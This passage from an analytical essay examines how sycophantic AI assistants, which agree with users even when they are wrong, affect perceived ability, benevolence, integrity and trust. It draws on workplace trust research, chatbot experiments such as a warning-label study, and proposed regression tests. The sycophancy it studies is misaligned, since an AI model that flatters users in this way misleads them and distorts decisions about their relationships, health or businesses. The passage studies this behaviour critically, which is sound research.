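| It looks out for what is important to me | Benevolence | Rises if the user wanted support |
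| It will go out of its way to help me | Benevolence | Little change, because agreeing takes no visible effort |
| It is well qualified | Ability | Rises only if the user infers skill from the agreement |

The statement about values is the clearest problem. If the assistant's agreement raised that statement's rating from 3 to 5 and changed no other rating, the average for integrity would rise by a third of a point, although the user had learned nothing about whether the assistant keeps its word. Without the statement, the scale would measure consistency and fairness more cleanly, but it would no longer measure integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it, because their definition includes principles that the user finds acceptable.

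The statement about needs and desires has a different fault in that it covers both, so a user who strongly agrees could mean either. Separate statements about what the user wants to hear and what would help them would show whether the user sees a difference.

Ratings on the fairness statement could serve as a check on the other integrity ratings. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic assistant raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. A user who likes the assistant's values but rates it low on fairness may have noticed this omission, and combining the two ratings into a single integrity score would hide the difference between them.

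Mayer and Davis had trouble finding which factors trust came from, even with survey statements written to measure them. They surveyed employees of a small plastics manufacturer three times over 14 months, during which the company replaced an unpopular staff appraisal system. In the two surveys they analysed, the correlations among ability, benevolence and integrity ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, but a model that treated the three factors and trust as separate fitted the answers significantly better than one that combined them all.

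The new system raised trust in management among the 22 employees who had experienced it, compared with 57 who had not. Ability, benevolence and integrity all rose, but none of the three rises was statistically significant. With 79 people, small rises spread over three factors are easy to miss. An experiment on agreement could have the same problem, and would need a far larger sample to show which factor rose most.

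### Two measures of trust in automation

Questionnaires for the performance, process and purpose model raise a further difficulty. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared two questionnaires that researchers use to measure trust in automation. Jian and colleagues built one in 2000 from words that people associate with trust and distrust. Chancey and colleagues built the other in 2017 by adapting an older questionnaire to Lee and See's three kinds of information.

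The data came from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments with an imperfect automatic alarm. Performance, process and purpose were distinct factors on the Chancey questionnaire, and trust and distrust were distinct factors on the Jian questionnaire. But the two questionnaires were only weakly related. Trust ratings on the Jian questionnaire predicted all three Chancey factors to a small or moderate degree, while distrust ratings predicted none.

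The choice of questionnaire could change how much people appear to trust an agreeable assistant. In one of the simulator experiments, giving students a third task raised trust scores on the Jian questionnaire but did not change them on the Chancey questionnaire. Someone who finds an assistant supportive but suspects it of agreeing just to please them could score high on both trust and distrust, and subtracting one score from the other would make that person look indifferent.

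The Chancey questionnaire separates Lee and See's factors, but it measures process and purpose more narrowly than the theory defines them. Its process items come from a scale of how understandable a system is, and its purpose items from a scale of faith in it. A user may find an agreeing assistant understandable because its answers sound like their own thoughts, without knowing how it reached them. Faith in an assistant also differs from believing that it has a positive orientation towards you, which is the part of purpose that flattery seems most likely to affect. The students in the experiments rated an alarm that had no access to their opinions, so their ratings can't show how people would answer these items about a machine that agrees with them.

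### Separate effects among people

There is better evidence that the factors of the 1995 model are distinct when people judge other people. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined 132 samples of adults in work settings. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated how strongly each factor predicted trust when the others stayed the same. In standard deviations, with *P* again standing for propensity, their result is

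*T* = 0.39*A* + 0.26*B* + 0.15*I* + 0.12*P*

All four coefficients were statistically significant. The factors were also strongly correlated, at 0.62 between ability and benevolence, 0.66 between ability and integrity, and 0.68 between benevolence and integrity. The equation can split each factor's total correlation with trust into its own contribution and the part it shares with the other predictors.

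| Factor | Total correlation with trust | Own contribution | Shared with other predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The factors' total correlations with trust are almost the same, but their own contributions differ. About three-quarters of integrity's correlation with trust comes from its correlation with the other factors, so an experiment that reported only the total correlations would make integrity seem to matter nearly as much as ability.

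A halo effect could account for some of the overlap between ability, benevolence and integrity. Colquitt and colleagues warn that many of the correlations may be too high because the same people rated both the factors and their own trust, and that respondents may find it hard to distinguish the three factors. Good managers may also tend to be both able and fair. A halo effect can't easily explain why the three factors have separate effects on trust, but most of the studies surveyed people only once, so the direction of cause is uncertain.

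These coefficients would be useful if they held for chatbots. Suppose agreement raised only one factor, by 0.3 standard deviations. The equation predicts that trust would rise by 0.12 if that factor was ability, 0.08 if it was benevolence and 0.05 if it was integrity. If all three rose by 0.3, trust would rise by 0.24. So even when scores for performance and moral trust are similar, the effect of agreement on people's willingness to rely on an assistant's advice could differ fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.24, depending on which factors rose.

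The workplace numbers may not apply to AI assistants, partly because users have less evidence to go on. Employees usually have time to see a manager be competent in one matter and unkind in another, so they have separate evidence for each factor. In a short conversation, a user may have little to go on except whether the assistant agreed, and would have to judge all three factors from that. The factors would then overlap more than they do at work, even without a halo effect.

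Integrity also correlated more strongly with trust in leaders (0.67) than in co-workers (0.13), though the co-worker figure comes from only four samples. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and promise-keeping matter more when the trustee has power over the trustor. An assistant can't promote or fire anyone, which makes it more like a co-worker, and its users may care little about its integrity until a bad answer harms them. But users who treat it as an authority on health or law may judge it more like a leader.

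Finally, the questionnaires need testing on chatbots. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues began building a new one because they found no established way to measure how trustworthy users think these models are. Users may well distinguish the three factors, but coefficients from workplace studies are poor evidence of how much each factor matters to them.

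An easy next step is to analyse Cheng and colleagues' ratings item by item, since their data are public. If *considerate* and *has goodwill* rose much more than *consistent* and *dependable*, that would suggest people take agreement mainly as a sign of benevolence. If *meticulous* rose as much as *considerate*, a halo effect would be more likely, because little in a conversation about a family quarrel shows whether an assistant is meticulous.

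## Whether agreement needs a new category of antecedent

Rating ability, benevolence and integrity separately could show which of them increase with agreement, but not whether they account for its whole effect on trust. A bakery owner might rate two assistants identically on all three and still have more trust in the one that agrees with her more. If that happened regularly, both models would be missing something.

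### What a new antecedent must do

Mayer and colleagues give no formal procedure for adding a fourth factor, but their defence of the first three implies three requirements. The new factor would have to be a quality that the trustor perceives in the trustee. It would have to be able to change while the other three stayed the same, although it could correlate with them. And because Mayer and colleagues want as few factors as possible, it would have to explain some of the trust that the other three do not.

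Mayer and colleagues argued that integrity and benevolence already covered reliability and openness, which Mishra had earlier treated as separate factors. They said an unreliable trustee would lose perceived integrity. They related openness to integrity when a person is open with everybody, and to benevolence when the person is open with the trustor.

Agreement is a behaviour that users can observe directly, so it doesn't qualify as a new antecedent. Ability, benevolence and integrity are lasting qualities that people infer from behaviour and use to predict what the trustee will do next. A new antecedent would also have to be a lasting quality, such as seeing things as the user does or judging independently of what the user wants to hear.

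### Agreement as evidence for the existing factors

The simplest answer is that the models need no new category, because agreement is trustee behavior that users take as a sign of ability, benevolence or integrity.

Behaviours make poor factors because their meaning depends on the circumstances. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager whose latest decision seems inconsistent with earlier ones. Employees may question the manager's integrity until they learn that the order came from higher up. Agreement is just as ambiguous. It made Cheng and colleagues' assistant seem more trustworthy, while many of Carro's participants called a chatbot unreliable because it confirmed every guess. Researchers would therefore learn little from treating agreement as a factor unless they also knew how users interpreted it.

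However, this account can explain any result a little too easily, because its defender can attribute a rise in trust to greater perceived benevolence and a fall to lower perceived integrity. The account is testable only if it predicts that agreement makes no further difference to trust among users with the same perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity.

### Similarity and responsivity

A relational factor would describe the user and the assistant as a pair. This has some appeal because agreement exists only between two parties, while a factor such as ability belongs to one of them. Similarity can also vary independently of the existing factors. For example, someone who shares your opinion of a business plan may be incompetent, indifferent to you and dishonest.

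Evidence that similarity adds much to trust at work is mixed at best. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, surveyed 194 managers and professionals and analysed 175 pairs of colleagues. Sharing an ethnic background had a correlation of −0.05 with how reliable managers thought a colleague was, although McAllister had expected it to raise this kind of trust. Sharing a gender also made almost no difference to it (0.03). Because colleagues of the same background can still disagree, these figures are weak evidence about shared opinions, which Mayer and colleagues expected to raise perceived benevolence.

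An agreement-seeking assistant also has no settled opinions that the user's could resemble. A better candidate for a relational antecedent would be how the assistant responds to the user. John Lee, one of the two people behind the 2004 performance, process and purpose model, has since moved in this direction. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, through what they call responsivity, rather than maximise trust or merely calibrate it. They also want research to cover how people influence automation, which the symmetry argument of 2004 had left out.

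In a later paper, Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, define responsivity as being able to foresee which responses will be useful, and to give them, as circumstances change in a setting with particular goals. They propose five criteria for judging it:

- *Ability*: the machine has the resources for its task and gives timely warning when it lacks them.
- *Human-centred*: it anticipates the person's needs and preferences, and notices when they have missed something.
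- *Collaboration*: it is clear who does what, and the machine takes the initiative when appropriate.
- *Contextualisation*: it understands its surroundings and monitors them for changes.
- *Prioritisation*: it puts shared goals ahead of the individual user's goals when the two conflict.

An agreement-seeking assistant would do badly on several of these. If it accepts the bakery's 150-customer comparison without comment, it has failed to point out something the owner missed. If the owner and a business partner both want the bakery to stay solvent, it has also put the owner's wish for reassurance ahead of that shared goal. Responsivity therefore gives designers a good description of what is wrong with agreement-seeking.

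Responsivity is less suitable as an antecedent of trust. Its criteria describe what the machine does, whether or not the user perceives it, and one of them is ability, which both models already include. Chiou and Jessica Lee were still developing a way to measure responsivity and knew of no existing instrument. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) lists the trust questionnaires of Jian, Chancey, and Malle and Ullman as designed for supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine and trust is one-way. Researchers can't simply use these questionnaires to study responsivity.

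In the warning-label experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues measured a related perception by asking people how far the chatbot had made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. This is a perception, as required, but "cared for" is very close to benevolence, and "validated" and "affirmed" come close to restating that the chatbot agreed. If the average of the six ratings predicted trust, researchers would still have to find out which of them was responsible.

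### An affective route

Perhaps agreement feels good, and the good feeling raises trust without changing what the user believes about the assistant. Lee and See give feeling a central place in trust, and they cite an experiment that suggests feeling might act before belief does. In a gambling task, healthy participants showed a bodily sign of emotion before making risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could explicitly recognise them as risky. If feelings can steer people away from a bad gamble this way, they might also draw people towards an agreeable adviser.

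McAllister distinguished two forms of trust at work that seem to fit this idea. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and competence. Affect-based trust rests on mutual care and concern, and was measured partly by agreement that both people would feel a sense of loss if one of them were transferred. The two forms correlated at 0.63, but a model that separated them fitted the answers better than one that combined them. Managers with more affect-based trust in a colleague kept closer track of that colleague's needs (a correlation of 0.31), while cognition-based trust was essentially unrelated to this (0.01).

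Two of McAllister's arguments apply to assistants, with opposite implications. First, people need some evidence of reliability before they take kindness at face value. Without it, they may see unusual helpfulness as ingratiation. A new user is therefore likely to be suspicious of an assistant that starts with compliments. Second, affect-based trust, once established, can survive the loss of the beliefs that supported it, because people excuse lapses or explain them away. A user who had felt supported for a year might stay attached to the assistant after catching it in a contradiction.

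Later research has cast doubt on McAllister's distinction. In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) asked 31 experts to classify the statements in five trust questionnaires. The experts classified McAllister's affect-based statements as "affective" only 43% of the time. Legood and colleagues argue that most of these statements record a judgment about the relationship, such as whether the colleague would respond caringly to a problem. Such a judgment is a belief that closely resembles perceived benevolence.

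They also combined 106 studies that had measured both cognition-based and affect-based trust. After correction for measurement error, the two forms correlated at 0.77 for trust in leaders and 0.69 for trust in co-workers. Neither was significantly more strongly related to job performance, job satisfaction or any other outcome they compared. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* provides some evidence that the distinction matters. High cognition-based trust could mostly make up for low affect-based trust when people were deciding whether to rely on someone, but not when they were deciding what to disclose. Feeling may therefore matter more to whether a user confides in an assistant about a marriage than to whether the user accepts its sales forecast.

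The 31 experts classed only one of the ability, benevolence and integrity statements in Mayer and Davis's questionnaire as mainly affective, by 23 votes to 8. It was the integrity statement about liking the person's values, the one whose score agreement can raise by itself. Some of what researchers record as integrity may therefore be liking.

Even if agreement does raise trust through feeling, the feeling is a state of the user, so it cannot be a fourth perceived quality of the assistant. It could still be an input to trust. Mayer and colleagues' formula already includes one input from the trustor, propensity, and a term for feeling could be added, although propensity is a stable trait and a user's mood can change within one conversation.

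### Perceived independence of judgment

Suppose a father who edits novels for a living tells his daughter that her manuscript is a masterpiece. He is good at his job, he loves her, and he believes what he says. She could rate him highly on ability, benevolence and integrity and still give his verdict little weight, because he would have loved the book whatever its quality.

Perceived independence is the extent to which a user believes an assistant would pass the counterfactual test by giving the same answer if the user had hoped for a different one. It can vary separately from ability, benevolence and integrity. A broken thermometer lacks ability, but its reading doesn't depend on what anybody hopes the temperature is. An able, loving and honest father may not be independent at all, so his daughter can doubt the independence of his judgment without doubting his other qualities.

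Perceived independence differs from the other candidates because it determines how much weight the rest of the evidence should get. The assistant's approval of a forecast is a sign of skill if the owner thinks the assistant would have objected to a bad one, but if the owner thinks it approves every forecast, that approval is not evidence of its skill, care or principles.

Mayer and colleagues describe this kind of discounting when they say that a strong organisational control system can inhibit trust, because people may interpret a trustee's actions as responses to the controls instead of signs of trustworthiness. A cashier who never steals under a camera hasn't given the owner much evidence of honesty. The user's approval can weaken the evidence about an assistant in a similar way, because the assistant may be agreeing to win that approval. But Mayer and colleagues treat controls as part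 of the context in which people judge ability, benevolence and integrity, not as a separate factor. A defender of the three factors could treat independence as context too.

The defender could also say that the father does lack ability, because ability is specific to a domain and he is bad at judging his own daughter's writing. This reply works, but if a domain can be as narrow as one person's work, then any reason for giving a wrong answer counts as a lack of ability, including a willingness to lie to that person. Ability would then no longer distinguish between different reasons for wrong answers.

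Independence fits more easily into Lee and See's 2004 model, because whether an assistant's answer depends on the user's opinion already counts as process information. This makes the case for a new category weaker in that model, although Lee and See's description of process covers whether algorithms suit the situation and does not address whether they defer to the operator.

### The regression test

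Researchers could test whether agreement has an effect of its own by randomly assigning people to an assistant that agrees with them or one that judges independently. Afterwards, participants would rate the assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity, and say how far they trusted it. The researchers would then estimate

*T* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃*I* + *b*₄*G* + *ε*

*T* is trust, and *A*, *B* and *I* are the ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity. *G* is 1 for the agreeing assistant and 0 for the other, and *ε* is what the equation leaves unexplained. The equation omits propensity to trust because random assignment makes it similar in both groups on average.

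Mayer and colleagues thought trust would be the hardest part of their model to measure, because willingness is hard to separate from the action that may follow. For the trust rating, it would be better to ask the bakery owner how willing they are to let the assistant prepare the loan application without checking its figures. Asking whether the assistant is trustworthy would repeat the other questions.

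If agreement works only through the three perceptions, *b*₄ should be zero. A value of 0.2 would mean that, among people who gave the same ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity, those with the agreeing assistant trusted it 0.2 points more. This would count against the view that the three factors are enough, but it wouldn't show what was missing, which could be a pleasant feeling, a sense of similarity or something nobody has proposed.

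It could also be an illusion. Suppose that agreement raises trust solely by raising perceived benevolence. Let *a* be the rise in perceived benevolence and *c* the amount of trust that each point of benevolence adds, so the total effect is *ca*. Ratings are imperfect, so let *r* be their reliability, the share of the variation in ratings within each group that reflects real differences in perception. With benevolence as the only rating in the equation, the regression gives

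*b*₂ = *cr*

*b*₄ = *ca*(1 − *r*)

If *a* is 0.5, *c* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.8, agreement adds 0.30 points of trust, all of it through benevolence. The regression attributes only 0.24 points to benevolence and the other 0.06 to agreement itself. This error occurs because the researchers know exactly which assistant each person used but only roughly how benevolent it seemed. The ratings therefore capture only part of the benevolence effect, and the regression attributes the rest to the type of assistant. A larger sample doesn't remove the false 0.06 and makes it look more certain.

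Adding the other factors can make the false coefficient larger. Suppose agreement doesn't affect perceived ability, and perceived ability doesn't affect trust, but perceived ability correlates with perceived benevolence at 0.65, about as strongly as the factors do in Colquitt and colleagues' workplace studies. If both ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the false coefficient rises from 0.06 to about 0.08. Researchers can reduce this problem with a statistical model that uses the several statements about each factor to estimate and remove the error in the ratings.

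The opposite mistake can occur if the integrity rating includes liking the assistant's values, because agreement will then raise that rating directly. The integrity coefficient may then include an effect that belongs to agreement, making *b*₄ too small.

Perceived independence needs a different test, because it may reverse the effect of agreement. If agreement raised trust by 0.4 points among users who thought the assistant independent, and lowered it by 0.4 among an equal number who didn't, the average effect would be zero. Researchers would have to let the effect of *G* differ with perceived independence, *N*, and could begin with each of the three perceptions. For ability, the equation would be

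*A* = *d*₀ + *d*₁*G* + *d*₂*N* + *d*₃*GN* + *ε*

A positive *d*₃ would mean that agreement makes an assistant seem more able mainly to users who believe it could have disagreed. Perceived independence would then affect trust through perceived ability, by changing how much users treat agreement as evidence of ability. It would be a fourth factor only if it also predicted trust among users with the same perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity, as it seems to for the novelist's daughter.

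### Perceived risk and self-confidence

Agreement can also change what users do without changing how much they trust the assistant. Both models include a way this could happen.

In Mayer and colleagues' rule, a trustor takes a risk when trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation. A bakery owner may moderately trust the assistant's figures but hesitate to use them in a loan application because so much depends on the bakery succeeding. If the assistant calls the plan sound, the bakery seems less likely to fail, and using the figures seems less risky. The owner then uses them without trusting the assistant any more than before.

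Perceived risk is supposed to exclude anything that depends on the trustee, but here the owner's estimate of the risk came from the trustee. In a similar example, Mayer and colleagues say that a farmer's view of meteorologists' accuracy affects perceived risk, because meteorologists don't control the weather. The assistant's approval can make the plan seem safer partly because the owner already believes the assistant, but a list of reasons for optimism can also persuade somebody who has no particular opinion of its source.

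The other route is through the user's confidence in their own judgment. Lee and See report that in Lee and Moray's 1994 study of a simulated plant, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the automation tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. Similarly, a study of drivers found that errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

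Agreement can raise self-confidence, as Rathje and colleagues found for political attitudes. Lee and Moray's result implies that this should make people rely on the assistant less. An owner whose forecasts the assistant always approves may conclude that they have a talent for forecasting and stop asking it.

An experimenter could easily miss this. In the simulated plant, an observer can see whether the operator controls the pump by hand or leaves it to the controller. But when an owner signs the lease after the assistant approves the plan, an observer can't tell from the signature whether the owner is following the assistant or their own opinion. In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, a user who ignored the assistant would appear to follow it 62% of the time if it never echoed the user, 81% if it echoed half the time and 100% if it always did. An experimenter can detect reliance only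 when the advice differs from the user's first answer, which never happens if the assistant always echoes the user.

People don't necessarily trust a copy of themselves as much as they trust themselves. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation whose performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. Users of an assistant that echoes them might likewise think it is worse than they are, yet still become more confident in the opinions it repeats.

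### Warnings that changed perceptions

If agreement influences people mainly through trust, lowering their trust should weaken that influence. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning-label experiment from June 2026 roughly tests this, because all the participants talked to the same sycophantic chatbot and only the labels differed. They rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right in the conflict they discussed, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

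The table shows how many standard deviations each warning moved these answers compared with no label. The last two rows also include 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Warning that the chatbot may agree even when the user is wrong | Same warning, plus its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
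| Belief in having been right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

All the changes in the first four rows were statistically significant, but none in the last two were. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this gap between perception and influence arises because a warning works on deliberate judgment, while agreement may work through feelings of being understood and cared for, which neither warning reduced. They also suggest that a label gives people a false sense of understanding how the chatbot works, which can make them rely on it more.

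The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the warnings lowered people's belief that they had been right by almost as much as they lowered performance trust, though the estimates for this belief were less precise. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the intervals for this belief include a reduction of that size. The experiment ruled out an improvement that large only for the intention to repair the relationship, and only with the longer warning.

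The figures are even compatible with the chatbot influencing people only through their trust in it. Suppose that each standard deviation of moral trust adds half a standard deviation to people's belief that they were right. A fall of 0.18 in moral trust would then lower that belief by 0.09, close to the estimate of 0.08 for the shorter warning. The warnings may have left the chatbot's influence largely intact simply because they reduced trust only a little.

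A stronger test would need to lower trust much further, for example by showing participants the same chatbot taking the other person's side in their quarrel. It would also need a comparison group whose chatbot doesn't take sides, to measure how much the agreeing chatbot had influenced participants. Researchers could then ask participants how badly the relationship would suffer if they did nothing, and how confident they were in their own judgment of the quarrel. If trust collapsed but those answers stayed where the agreeing chatbot had moved them, its influence would not have depended on trust.
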